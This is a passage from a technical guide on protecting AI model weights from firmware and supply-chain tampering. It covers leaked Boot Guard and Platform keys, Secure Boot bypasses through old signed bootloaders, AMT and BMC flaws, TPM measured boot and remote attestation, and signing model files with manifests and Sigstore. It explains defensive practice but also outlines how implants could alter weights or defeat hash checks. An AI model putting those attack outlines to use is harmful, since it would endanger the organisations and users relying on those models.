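In another such leak in 2025, Clevo, which builds laptops and firmware for other brands, included Boot Guard private keys in a firmware update package that anyone could download. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) explains that an attacker would need write access to the flash chip, through physical access or a privileged update program. Clevo reportedly withdrew the package but had announced no public remedy when CERT/CC last revised the notice, in October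 2025. Owners of affected laptops may not know that Clevo made them.

Secure Boot also had a key failure, PKfail, which Binarly disclosed in July 2024. American Megatrends (AMI), one of the main firmware suppliers, had generated a Platform Key for testing. PC makers were supposed to replace it with their own, but many shipped products with the test key. Binarly (2024) lists several such keys, most with "DO NOT TRUST" in the certificate's name. An attacker who holds the private half of a device's Platform Key can change all the lists below it, for example by adding his own certificate to DB.

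Binarly then opened a free checking service. TechSpot reports that users uploaded more than 10,000 firmware images, of which 791, or about 8 per cent, contained an untrusted Platform Key. People who already suspected a problem may have been more likely to use the service. The affected products included medical devices, voting machines and cash machines. Unlike the fuses behind Boot Guard, the Platform Key is stored in rewritable memory, so owners can replace it by installing a firmware update or using a tool that Microsoft and its partners released.

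These cases limit a claim made for vPro in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195.003 Compromise Hardware Supply Chain*, which lists Boot Guard and Secure Boot as protection against tampering before a product reaches the customer. According to its comment, Secure Boot can address threats that change a boot component's signature. Someone who alters a PC's firmware in a warehouse would change the signature, but a supplier who holds the signing key, or a thief who has copied it, can sign the altered firmware correctly.

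### Genuine boot software with known flaws

An attacker may not need a signing key if he can find an old program that Microsoft has signed and nobody has revoked. BlackLotus, a bootkit (malware that loads before the operating system) that became public in 2023, got past Secure Boot with an outdated but genuine copy of the Windows boot manager. Installing the newer version does not protect the victim, because the attacker supplies the old copy.

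Microsoft's fix has been slow because revoking a boot manager can also stop legitimate recovery disks and installation media from starting. According to *Additional guidance for devices using Secure Boot to address CVE-2023-24932*, a copy of Microsoft's text, the updates of 9 May 2023 included the protections but left them off by default. Administrators have to test them first, and Microsoft warns that even reformatting the disk will not undo a revocation. More than three years later, ESET still said that the 2011 Windows certificate involved would be revoked "soon".

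In July 2026, ESET reported a similar weakness in eleven old "shims". A shim is a small bootloader that Microsoft signs so that a Linux distribution can start on ordinary PCs. It then checks the rest of the distribution's software with the distributor's own key. The oldest shims accept Linux bootloaders with long-known flaws and predate revocation by version number. They work on any machine that trusts Microsoft's third-party certificate from 2011, even if it has never run Linux. ESET demonstrated the attack by running unsigned code on a machine with Secure Boot switched on. Microsoft added the eleven to DBX on 9 June 2026, so machines with that update are safe from these shims.

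PC makers sign boot software too. CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026), published a week and a half after Microsoft's update, lists diagnostic and other tools signed by companies including Acer, ASUS, Gigabyte and Toshiba. An attacker with administrator rights or physical access could use one of these tools to run their own code before the operating system starts, but only on a machine whose DB trusts that maker's certificate. The fix is again an update to DBX.

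### The certificates that expired in 2026

Microsoft issued its original Secure Boot certificates in 2011. The one that authorises changes to DB and DBX expired on 24 June 2026, the one for third-party boot software on 27 June, and the one for the Windows bootloader on 19 October. *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (Maldonado, 2026) confirmed on 24 October that they had all expired.

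A PC without the 2023 replacement certificates still starts and installs ordinary Windows updates. But Microsoft says such a PC can no longer receive updates to the Windows boot manager, DB or DBX, or fixes for newly discovered flaws in the early boot process.

The certificates' expiry does not block the vulnerable old shims. According to ESET, firmware ignores the expiry date when it checks a signature, so it accepts anything signed with a 2011 certificate until the program or the certificate is revoked. The eleven shims were revoked in June, 15 days before the first certificate expired. A PC that has missed the new certificates will keep trusting any vulnerable old program that researchers find next, because it won't receive the revocation.

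Most Windows PCs get the new certificates through monthly updates. Some need a firmware update from the PC maker first, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026), and organisations should plan the change for their servers themselves. A company could easily overlook a few old training servers because they appear to work normally.

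The Device security page of the Windows Security app has shown the state of the certificates since April 2026. The page's coloured badge is not enough on its own, because in the first version of the feature a user could turn it from yellow to green by dismissing the warning, according to Microsoft's *IT admin guide*.

### What altered firmware could do to a model

CERT/CC warns that code that runs before the operating system starts can load malicious components into its core, the kernel, and can survive a reinstallation. Security software may never detect this code because that software starts later. Researchers and attackers have demonstrated this on ordinary PCs. None of the cases above involved an AI model, so the effects on one are inferred.

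Malicious code in the kernel could change some of the weights after the loader has put them in main memory. It could also alter the loader's hash check so that the comparison always succeeds. It might leave the weights alone and change the model's answers on their way to the user, or swap batches of training data as the training program reads them.

Tampering with a model through a firmware implant faces practical obstacles. The flash chip on a motherboard usually holds only tens of megabytes, so the implant couldn't carry a replacement for a large model, although it could change a few weights or download a file. It would also have to find the weights in memory, and an update to the loader could break it. For an attacker who already has administrator rights and wants to tamper with a model once, editing the model file is much easier.

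An attacker has more reason to target firmware if he expects the victim to clean up. A company that found tampering might delete the model, rebuild the operating system and restore the approved weights from a backup, but an implant in the flash chip could survive and tamper with the restored copy. A confidential virtual machine is designed to protect a model even from the host's firmware, though researchers have used malicious firmware to defeat AMD's version.

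### Remote repair through AMT

Active Management Technology (AMT) is the part of vPro that lets an IT department control a PC whose operating system won't start. It runs on a controller in the chipset and has its own access to the network. A technician can remotely restart the machine, see its screen, change its firmware settings and start a repair system. In its 2026 report, Intel calls AMT's remote control of keyboard, video and mouse a primary recovery tool for PCs that crash to a blue screen.

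AMT is less useful against a firmware implant, because reinstalling Windows through AMT does not change the flash chip that holds the firmware. A technician can also start a firmware update remotely, but the compromised firmware may take part in installing the update.

An attacker who gained control of AMT would have the technician's powers, at a level that security software can't observe. In May 2017, Intel disclosed a flaw (CVE-2017-5689) that let someone on the network take over AMT without the password on PCs whose owners had set AMT up. Intel fixed it in firmware, but each PC maker had to distribute the fix. In January 2018, the security company F-Secure reported that many laptops still had AMT's default password, so a person left alone with one of them for a short time could set up remote access.

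A company that doesn't use AMT should disable it in the firmware settings and still change the default password. A company that does use it should protect the AMT password as carefully as an administrator's, allow connections only from a separate management network, and include AMT in its firmware updates. These steps are especially important for the accountancy firm with a model on every laptop, because one stolen AMT password might give an attacker access to the whole fleet.

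### Recovering from damaged firmware

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a guideline on firmware resilience, SP 800-193, in 2018. Its recommendations cover protection, detection and recovery. Protection means that the machine accepts only authenticated updates and blocks every other way of writing firmware. Detection means that it identifies unauthorised changes to firmware or to the critical data firmware uses, preferably before running it. Recovery means that it can restore the firmware and data from a trusted copy, using a mechanism that the damaged firmware cannot interfere with.

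BIOS Guard mainly prevents tampering. Boot Guard detects it but can't repair the firmware, so in verify mode an attacker who corrupts the first block disables the PC. For recovery, Intel introduced Firmware Guard with the 12th generation. If the power fails during a firmware update, the PC starts from its last good version and tries the update again. If an update fails in some other way, the firmware restores itself from a spare copy, which requires the PC maker to fit a larger flash chip. Intel describes this as a remedy for failed updates. It wouldn't remove a malicious version with a valid signature, because that update would have succeeded.

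Servers can have Platform Firmware Resilience, which Intel lists as the platform root of trust for servers. It uses a separate programmable chip on the server's board to protect the firmware. When the server is switched on, this chip keeps the processor from starting until it has checked the signatures on the firmware in flash, including the firmware of the management controller through which administrators run the server remotely. If a check fails, the chip restores the firmware from a protected copy. While the server runs, the chip monitors the connections to the flash chips and blocks writes that its rules don't allow.

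Because the chip is separate, recovery doesn't depend on code that might be compromised. The chip still relies on signatures, so an attacker with a stolen signing key could bypass it, just as they could bypass Boot Guard. The protected copy also needs updating, or recovery could restore an old version with a known flaw. Server makers choose whether to include the feature, and buyers should ask which firmware it covers, since drives, network cards and GPUs have their own.

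If a company suspects an implant on a machine without such a feature, it is safest to replace the motherboard or have the maker rewrite the chip with external equipment. The company should then check the weight files, training data and hash records against copies from a different machine, because clean firmware does not repair files the implant has already changed.

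## Measuring a machine and checking its report before giving it work

Boot Guard and Secure Boot run their checks inside the machine. A company with several hundred training servers can't tell remotely whether those checks ran, and it can't rely on the operating system to report this if someone has altered the firmware. Measured boot keeps a record of the boot process that later software cannot rewrite. Another computer can then request a signed copy of the record before it gives the machine a dataset, a decryption key or a job.

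### Recording each stage in the TPM

During a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one and adds the hash to the TPM before running it. A typical TPM has 24 registers for this purpose, known as Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Only one operation changes a register during start-up, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, which documents open-source firmware code that many PC makers build on:

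new value = H(old value || measurement)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, the measurement is the hash of the next stage, and the two bars mean that the strings are joined end to end. Engineers call this operation extending the register. Software cannot set a start-up register to a chosen value, and these registers reset to zero only when the machine restarts.

A toy hash function, the remainder after division by 997, is simple enough to show the effect by hand. Suppose the approved firmware, bootloader and kernel have the measurements 412, 087 and 655, and an attacker alters the bootloader, which changes its measurement to 590.

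| Stage | Approved machine | Machine with the altered bootloader |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 000 | 000 |
| Firmware | H(000412) = 412 | H(000412) = 412 |
| Bootloader | H(412087) = 326 | H(412590) = 829 |
| Kernel | H(326655) = 636 | H(829655) = 151 |

Both machines run the same kernel, but they finish with different values because each new value depends on the old one. The altered bootloader can't remove the evidence, since the firmware recorded 590 before the bootloader ran. It can submit a false measurement for the kernel, and a measurement of 143 would bring the register back to 636. Anyone can work out that number when the calculation uses division by 997, but nobody knows a practical way to find the equivalent number with SHA-256.

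The method fails if the attacker controls the code that takes the first measurement, because he can then submit the approved numbers for every stage. On a PC with Boot Guard, Intel's signed module protects this step. In measure mode, the module itself extends the TPM register. If it only verifies, the firmware can extend the register with a hash that the module has already checked. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* reproduces the log of an Intel machine running Ubuntu. The first of the log's 136 measured entries is for code that Boot Guard measured.

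By convention, each register covers one kind of code or configuration, so a change to one kind leaves the other registers alone:

| Register | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | The motherboard's firmware, and its configuration |
| 2 and 3 | Boot drivers from plug-in cards, and their configuration |
| 4 and 5 | The bootloader and attempts to start it, and its configuration with the disk's partition table |
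| 6 | Whatever the manufacturer chooses |
| 7 | Secure Boot's keys and lists, and the entries that approved the boot software |
| 8 and 9 | What the bootloader measures, including parts of the operating system |
| 10 | What the operating system measures, for example with Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) |
| 17 to 22 | A late launch, such as Intel's TXT |

Firmware should not measure anything that changes from one start to the next, such as the clock or the fan speed, or anything that identifies one machine, such as its serial number. Identical servers with the same firmware and settings should therefore produce the same values in the early registers, so a company can use one set of reference values for many of them.

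Some entries are accurate only if the firmware reports its own state correctly. For example, if someone turns off DMA protection, the firmware should record this in register 7. The motherboards in CERT/CC's December 2025 notice reported that protection was active when it was not, so they probably recorded nothing unusual.

None of these registers covers model weights by default. An administrator can configure IMA to hash data files as Linux opens them, but the loader still has to check whether a weights file is the right one.

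### Asking for the report

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how to request and check such a record. It is written for the owners of routers and switches, but a server with a TPM works in much the same way. It follows the wider scheme described in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), which does not depend on a particular type of processor.

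1. The software's supplier gives the verifier signed reference values.
2. The verifier sends the machine a nonce, which is a random number that it uses only once, and lists the registers it wants.
3. The TPM signs the register values together with the nonce, using a private key that never leaves it. The result is a quote.
4. The machine sends the quote with its event log, a list of everything it measured.
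5. The verifier checks both and decides whether to trust the machine.

Fedorkow and his co-authors list several reasons for a verifier to distrust a machine's quote. The signature may be wrong, or the quote may arrive too late to count as fresh. The nonce may also not match, in which case the machine may have sent an old quote from before an attack. If the quote passes these checks, the verifier recalculates the registers from the log and compares the result with the signed values. If they agree, it compares the relevant log entries with the reference values.

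In the toy example, the altered machine's log lists 412, 590 and 655. Recalculating from these entries gives 151, which matches the quote, so the log is accurate. The entry 590 differs from the reference value 087, so the verifier knows that the bootloader changed. If the attacker edits the log to show 087, recalculating gives 636, which doesn't match the 151 in the quote. The log needs no separate protection because the verifier can detect edits by checking it against the quote.

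The TPM should sign quotes with a key that it uses for nothing else, because malware could otherwise write a false quote and have the TPM sign it as ordinary data. A certificate links this key to the machine's serial number, so that a compromised machine can't pass off a sound machine's quote as its own. The owner still needs to restrict physical access to the machine, because a thief who moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit machine may produce reports that look identical to real ones.

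A verifier also needs a policy for differences that could be innocent. For example, Fedorkow and colleagues note that one administrator might treat starting a machine from a removable drive as a security violation, while another might treat it as an authorised repair. They also suggest keeping the reports confidential, since a list of software versions helps an attacker choose a known flaw to exploit.

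The check has no effect unless something depends on its result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, warns that a verifier does nothing for security if it only logs results "in a place nobody checks". In a training cluster, the verifier could control whether the scheduler sends a server any jobs and whether the server can reach the dataset. A verifier can make the same kind of decision about a confidential virtual machine, using a different kind of quote that doesn't depend on the host's TPM.

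### Intel TXT and the late launch

An ordinary measured boot includes everything the firmware ran, so one exploitable component early in the chain of measurements can make the later ones worthless. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT) starts a new chain after the firmware has run. The operating system or hypervisor issues a special instruction, and the processor loads and checks a module signed by Intel. The module then measures the software that will run next, which Intel calls the measured launch environment.

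These measurements go into the late-launch registers. Before a launch, register 17 holds all ones, and only the launch can set it to zero. Ordinary software can't imitate the result by extending the register, because it would start from the wrong value. So a flaw in the code that displays the maker's logo, like those in LogoFAIL, shouldn't let an attacker choose what register 17 records.

However, the firmware's SMM code keeps running through the launch. In 2009, researchers Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska used compromised SMM code to bypass TXT. This is why Intel's one-time System Security Report matters.

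If the report shows that SMM code cannot reach the operating system's memory, the operating system relies on the locks described earlier to keep that code out. If the report shows that it can, a company should not treat the late launch as protection against compromised firmware.

### Sealing a disk key or a model key

A TPM can also act on the registers without a remote verifier by sealing a key, which means storing it so that the TPM releases it only when chosen registers have expected values. BitLocker uses sealing to unlock a drive. On UEFI PCs, BitLocker's policies use registers 11 to 14, according to TianoCore's *Other Trusted Boot chains*, and Windows normally includes register 7 if Secure Boot is on.

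The choice of registers affects security and convenience. A key sealed to register 4 becomes unavailable after any bootloader update until someone seals it again. Register 7 records the certificate used to verify the bootloader rather than the bootloader's hash, so its value can stay the same through an update. Its value also stays the same if an attacker substitutes an old, flawed bootloader signed under the same certificate, like the one BlackLotus used. The TPM may then release the key to the attacker's software.

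A company can protect a model on a training server in the same way. It encrypts the weights, seals the decryption key to the approved register values and stores only the encrypted file on disk. A server with altered firmware then can't open the file. Malware that arrives after start-up may still be able to get the key from the TPM, because it leaves the registers unchanged. The loader can reduce this risk by extending one of the registers as soon as it has the key, which prevents the TPM from releasing the key again before a restart. However, malware with administrator rights can still read the key from main memory.

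The alternative is to keep the key on another computer, which releases it after checking a quote. This needs a network connection, but the company can change the policy for every server at once and stop releasing the key to a machine it no longer trusts. Sealing suits the accountancy firm's laptops better, because they have to work offline.

TPMs have weaknesses too. A separate TPM chip sends a released key over wires on the motherboard, and researchers have read keys there with inexpensive equipment. Intel's built-in Platform Trust Technology avoids those wires but had a flaw in 2025. According to Supermicro, a large server maker, a logged-in user could exploit the flaw to disrupt the machine.

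### Firmware outside the usual registers

A PC-style check covers most of what runs on the main processor during start-up. A server for training large models may also contain eight GPUs, several network cards, many drives and a baseboard management controller (BMC), each with its own firmware. The BMC, a small computer with its own network connection, does for a server roughly what AMT does for a vPro PC.

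Register 2 covers drivers that a card supplies for the main processor to run during start-up. It does not cover the firmware running on these devices, although it can appear to. TianoCore says a platform should measure device firmware as well, but its code for doing so is a prototype, and TianoCore leaves the measurement of other separate controllers to each manufacturer.

A drive with altered firmware could return different weights from the ones stored on it, and a network card with altered firmware could change training data on its way between servers. Malicious GPU firmware could change the model's arithmetic. A hash check in the loader should detect the changed weights but not the changed arithmetic. These are inferences from what each device does, not reported attacks on models.

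### Two attacks on management controllers

In March 2025, the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller software from AMI that several server makers use. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, let an attacker who could reach the controller's management interface take full control without a password. According to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*, the attacker could then install malware, rewrite the motherboard's firmware, damage the hardware with excess voltage or restart the server endlessly.

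The Hacker News (2025) listed the eight-GPU HPE Cray XD670 among the servers confirmed as vulnerable. AMI had patches ready by 11 March 2025, but each server maker had to build the fix into its own firmware, and owners had to take servers out of service to install it. Nobody had reported an attack at that stage. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* shows that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025, with a 16 July deadline for action. Eclypsium says it was the first BMC flaw on the list. Neither record identifies a victim or mentions an altered model.

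Measured boot would have given only partial warning of such an attack. If the attacker used the controller to rewrite the motherboard's firmware, register 0 should change at the next restart. If he stayed in the controller, the registers would probably look normal on any server that doesn't measure the controller's firmware. In 2019, Eclypsium demonstrated that malicious controller firmware could remain on a rented server after one customer left and affect the next customer. Someone who rents a whole GPU server should therefore ask how the provider checks the controller between customers.

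Supermicro's controllers had a different weakness, in the signature check on firmware updates. Researchers at NVIDIA found that an attacker with administrative access to the controller could make it accept an altered image, and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) reports that Binarly bypassed this fix (CVE-2025-7937) and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198). A successful attack gave the attacker lasting control of the controller and access to the server's operating system. The attacker might not need administrative access, since Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* notes that he could trick an administrator into installing the image.

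The second flaw also defeated the controller's root of trust on the X13SEM-F motherboard. At startup, the controller checked only its bootloader, so it ran an altered kernel. A buyer who saw "root of trust" on the specification sheet had no way to know that it covered only the bootloader. CISA's assessment in MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) records no known exploitation but rates the technical impact as "total".

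Binarly then also bypassed the next round of fixes, and Supermicro released a third in January 2026. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, examined the third round on two motherboards and concluded that the problem was finally fixed, with two reservations. Supermicro hadn't replaced its signing keys, although other checks now block the old versions. On the X13SEM-F, the new checks run within the controller's ordinary operating system, so an attacker who already has full rights there might bypass them.

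Both cases call for the same precautions as AMT: a separate management network, new passwords and regular firmware updates. A company should also secure the controller as strictly as the server's operating system, because the controller can override the operating system.

### How devices report on themselves

A device can report on its own firmware if it has a secret that the firmware can't misuse. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, provides one in a small amount of hardware:

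1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique secret.
2. At power-on, fixed code in the chip hashes the first layer of changeable firmware and combines the hash with the secret to make a new value.
3. The chip locks the original secret away until the next reset.
4. The first layer uses the new value to derive its keys. It then hashes the second layer and signs a certificate containing that hash, and so on up.

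If someone alters the first layer in DICE, the chip produces a different value and therefore different keys, which the manufacturer's certificate doesn't cover. A change to the second layer puts an unexpected hash in that layer's certificate. DICE needs no separate TPM, so it suits drives and network cards.

The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) is a standard for communication between a device and the server that contains it. The server can request the device's certificates, send a nonce and receive signed measurements. The two can also set up an encrypted connection. TianoCore recommends extending the results into registers 2 and 3, so that an ordinary TPM quote would cover the devices too.

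SPDM specifies the messages but can't guarantee that the device's measurements of itself are accurate. Malicious firmware with access to the signing key could report the hash of the approved version. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, is an open design for the part of a chip that takes these measurements. It keeps the keys and measurements away from the rest of the chip's firmware and derives its identity in the same way as DICE. Outsiders can inspect the design, but they can't easily confirm that a finished chip follows it.

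### What current AI servers support

TPM 2.0 and measured boot are standard on modern servers from the main makers. Beyond that, support varies by component. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs from the H100 generation onward can return signed measurements over SPDM, and NVIDIA supplies reference values for their firmware. The Trusted Computing Group says that newer accelerators are adding SPDM, which suggests that older ones may lack it.

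It is hard to tell from a brochure which security features a server supports. Supermicro's list for recent servers, for example, includes a silicon root of trust, TPM 2.0, remote attestation and SPDM management. But Supermicro warns that some features may not apply to all products, and a note describes SPDM management as planned for the fourth quarter of 2024. The list also doesn't show which GPUs, network cards or drives in a particular server would answer an SPDM request.

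There is even less evidence for Caliptra and DICE, because they sit inside chips and few server specifications mention them. Even a company that helped found Caliptra may not include it in its current products. A buyer should ask the server maker for a sample report from the exact configuration on offer. If the report doesn't cover the BMC, GPUs, network cards and drives, with reference values to compare them against, the buyer should assume that nobody is checking their firmware.

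### Keeping reference values current

New firmware changes register 0, and an update to Secure Boot's lists changes register 7. Register 7 therefore changed on every machine that received the new certificates or Microsoft's June 2026 revocation of eleven old shims. Boot settings can also change the measurements. The systemd project, whose software starts many Linux systems, says its bootloader measures its own configuration file and any options the user passes to the kernel. A company that compared only final values could see its whole fleet fail the check after a routine change.

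Preparing the values in advance is safer. The company gets the update from a source it has verified, installs it on an isolated machine, records the new measurements and adds them to the verifier's list before updating the other machines. It should remove the old values once the update is complete. Otherwise, an attacker could return a server to the previous firmware, with its known flaws, and the server would still pass the check.

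Early start-up runs in a fixed order, so a supplier can publish one expected value for each version. Once the operating system is running, programs start in varying order, so the final value of register 10 is unpredictable. The verifier then has to check the log, which may cover thousands of files. Fedorkow and colleagues suggest recording rare and important events, such as configuration changes, in a different register from these routine measurements.

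Their scheme requires suppliers to publish signed reference values, but not every maker of PCs, servers or cards does. The formats and procedures are also unsettled. Birkholz and Fossati's (2026) text for the Internet Engineering Task Force on the reference values and other inputs that verifiers need was still a draft in March 2026.

Without the supplier's values, the owner can measure a new machine and treat the result as correct. This reveals later changes but not tampering before delivery. Comparing machines from separate deliveries helps, since an implant in only one of them would show up as a difference. For new vPro PCs, the transit report described earlier gives some further evidence. Intel says the report also records whether anyone started the PC on the way.

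### Changes after the measurement

A fresh nonce proves that the TPM signed the quote recently, but most of the measurements in the quote date from the last restart. If a training server has been running for six weeks, register 0 holds the measurement of the firmware it started with. An attacker could have rewritten the flash chip yesterday, and the register would not change until the next restart.

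Malware can also take over a program in memory after the system has measured the program's file. IMA measures files as Linux opens them, but Fedorkow and his co-authors leave continuous checking of memory to future research. For an important training run, the company can restart each server, check its quote and start the job immediately. Restarting removes implants that exist only in memory and updates the firmware measurements, but it doesn't protect against an attack that begins during the run. The same registers can record events during training, but only if an uncompromised program submits them.

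### When a machine fails the check

A failed check may come from an outdated reference value, a faulty component, a bug in the checking software or an attack. In every case, the scheduler should first stop sending the machine work, and the verifier should withhold keys and access to data. An operator should save the quote and the log before restarting the server, because the restart clears the registers.

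The first log entry that doesn't match usually helps narrow down the cause. If it corresponds to a recent firmware update and appears on every updated server, the reference list is probably out of date. If it appears on a single server and nobody can account for it, the company should treat it as a possible compromise, handle the firmware and files as it would after any suspected implant, and change any passwords and keys the server held. A second quote that passes isn't enough to clear the machine, because an intermittent failure could come from a fault or from an attacker who has since removed the evidence.

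False failures are disruptive in large clusters. Suppose a training run needs 1,000 servers and each check wrongly fails one time in a thousand, independently of the others. The chance that all pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so false failures would block most attempts to start the run. The Trusted Computing Group warns that in AI supercomputers, which have almost no spare machines, one bad signal could lead operators to write off hardware worth millions. It argues that scrapping machines becomes defensible only when nearly all failures reflect real problems.

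Keeping a few spare servers that have already passed lets the run start while someone examines a machine that failed, so operators under pressure have less reason to use the failed machine before investigating it. If the company allows exceptions, two people should approve each one, because an insider who can approve them alone can put a compromised server back into use. Each exception should also expire after a set time.

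## Signing model weights and checking them at loading

A server that passes attestation can still load the wrong model, so the loader has to check the weights itself. It must get the approved hash from a source the attacker can't change. If the company had kept the hash in a text file beside the weights, the man who replaced the loan model could have replaced the hash too. A digital signature removes this weakness because the loader needs only the company's public key to check it, and nobody can sign replacement weights without the private key.

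### From the finished model to the loader

A large language model is usually distributed as a folder containing weight files (often dozens), a configuration file that describes the network's structure, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model reads. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could pair the weights of one version with the tokenizer of another, and every signature would still be valid. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore recommends a single signature over a manifest, a list of all the files and their hashes.

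1. The publisher finishes changing the model and hashes every file in the folder.
2. A signing program writes each file's path and hash into a manifest.
3. A hardware device that holds the private key signs the manifest. The publisher distributes the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.
4. Before opening any model file, the loader checks the signature with a public key it already has.
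5. The loader hashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. It refuses to load the model if a hash differs, a file is missing or the folder contains a file that the manifest doesn't list.
6. The loader compares the model's name and version with the ones it is supposed to run, and refuses a version that is too old.

The Coalition advises publishers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its release. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) also argues for checking before every use, and cites an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models. Encrypting the download does not replace these checks, because the encryption protects the model only until it arrives, as Sharif points out in an Internet draft on attesting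 AI models.

The public key must also come from a trusted source. Users following the instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the models. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A company should obtain the certificate once, confirm it through a separate channel and install it with its loaders.

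The loader also needs protection, because malware with administrator rights on the accountancy firm's laptops could replace the public key or remove the check. This is another reason to put the loader in a separate virtual machine.

### Preventing a return to an older version

Old signatures stay valid, so an attacker with write access could put back an earlier version of the loan model that has a known weakness, along with its genuine manifest.

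To prevent this, the company can add a small file with the model's name and version number to the folder before signing, and have the loader reject versions below a set minimum. The name is needed because an attacker could otherwise substitute a different model that the company had also signed. The attacker must not be able to lower the minimum version. Laptops that work offline can store it in a TPM counter that only goes up, while servers can get it from a central service. If a new release turns out badly, the company can sign the old weights again under a higher version number.

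### The OpenSSF specification and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a free program for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced it in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented its signature format as a standard. An OMS signature file works with any model format and contains the manifest, the signature and whatever a verifier needs to check the signature. Publishers can sign with an ordinary key pair, a company certificate or Sigstore.

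Sigstore lets people sign software without keeping a long-term key. The signer logs in with an account, such as one from Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and receives a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a new key. The program signs the manifest with this key, and Sigstore records the signing in a public log from which nobody can delete entries. The verifier checks for the expected account instead of a particular key. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. An unexpected entry can expose a stolen account, but only after the thief has signed something.

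NVIDIA says it became the first major model hub to offer signatures in March 2025. The announcement says NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, but its NVIDIA AI Enterprise security documentation says it has "started signing" and aims for complete coverage eventually. Customers can check for the "Signed" badge on the exact version they download.

Others have adopted signing more tentatively. According to IBM's *Signature verification*, IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but regards the feature as experimental. OpenSSF has also built a prototype with Kaggle, Google's model hub. The October 2025 release of the signing program was still labeled "Alpha".

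Hugging Face, the best-known public hub, let publishers sign individual changes to a model's folder but not the finished model. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found that few publishers did so. It also noted that any organisation member with write permission could modify all of the organisation's models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reported that Hugging Face did not reveal users' public keys, so outsiders had to rely on the website to check whether a signature was valid.

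A signature also protects a model only if someone checks it. NIM, NVIDIA's packaged software for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with checksums, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step for the user. A checksum reveals a damaged download, but if it comes from the same hub as the model, an attacker who controls the hub can change both.

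### Looking after the signing key

The safest place for a private key is a hardware security module, a device that computes signatures internally and never releases the key. The OMS program can use such devices through the standard PKCS#11 interface. With suitable software, the TPM in a vPro PC can serve the same purpose, which may be enough for a small company.

Keeping the signing key in a hardware device stops a thief from copying it, but the device can't verify that a request to sign is legitimate. The OMS program can read the device's PIN from a file, which is convenient for automated releases, but malware on the machine running it could use the same PIN to sign an altered model.

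Intruders planted code in the build system of SolarWinds, a maker of network software, and the company signed the result with its own key. The Coalition cites this attack, discovered in December 2020, as an example of a leaked signing key, but it is better described as misuse of the key. A hardware security module would not have prevented it. Sigstore has a similar weakness, because anyone who takes over a signer's account can sign. If the account belongs to an automated release process, anyone who can edit that process may be able to sign.

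A company should therefore not sign model weights on its training servers. The two people who approve each signature should first compare the manifest with the hashes of the version that the company tested.

If the signing key leaks, the company has to install a new public key in every loader and sign its untampered models again. This is much easier than recovering from a leaked Boot Guard key, which the hardware will always accept. The company may still struggle to tell which old signatures are genuine, because a thief can backdate an ordinary signature. Sigstore's log avoids this by recording when each signing took place.

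### Rechecking one part with a Merkle tree

With one hash per file, a program can recheck a single file without rechecking the others. A Merkle tree makes this possible for much smaller parts. To build one, a program divides the data into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. The publisher has to sign only the root.

The toy hash function from the previous section (the remainder after division by 997) can show how this works for a four-layer model. If the publisher retrains the third layer, its hash changes from 655 to 143.

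| Level | Approved model | After retraining layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 412, 087, 655, 590 | 412, 087, 143, 590 |
| Pairs | H(412087) = 326 and H(655590) = 561 | 326 (reused) and H(143590) = 022 |
| Root | H(326561) = 542 | H(326022) = 003 |

The publisher needs only the new layer and two stored hashes, 590 and 326, to work out the new root. The number of stored hashes needed grows slowly with the size of the model. A 140 GB model divided into blocks of 8,192 bytes has about 17 million blocks, but rechecking one block takes at most 25 stored hashes, or 800 bytes with SHA-256.

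The saving depends on knowing what changed. If fine-tuning alters one of 80 equal layers, the publisher can hash 1.75 GB instead of 140 GB. A loader checking for tampering has to hash everything it will use, because an attacker could have changed any layer. It can't rely on stored hashes alone, since they describe the approved layers, which may not match what is on the disk now.

### How long the check takes

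A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, so a processor that hashes 2 GB per second would take 70 seconds to check it. One of the signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue, a version of Llama 3.1, is nearly as large at 131 GB.

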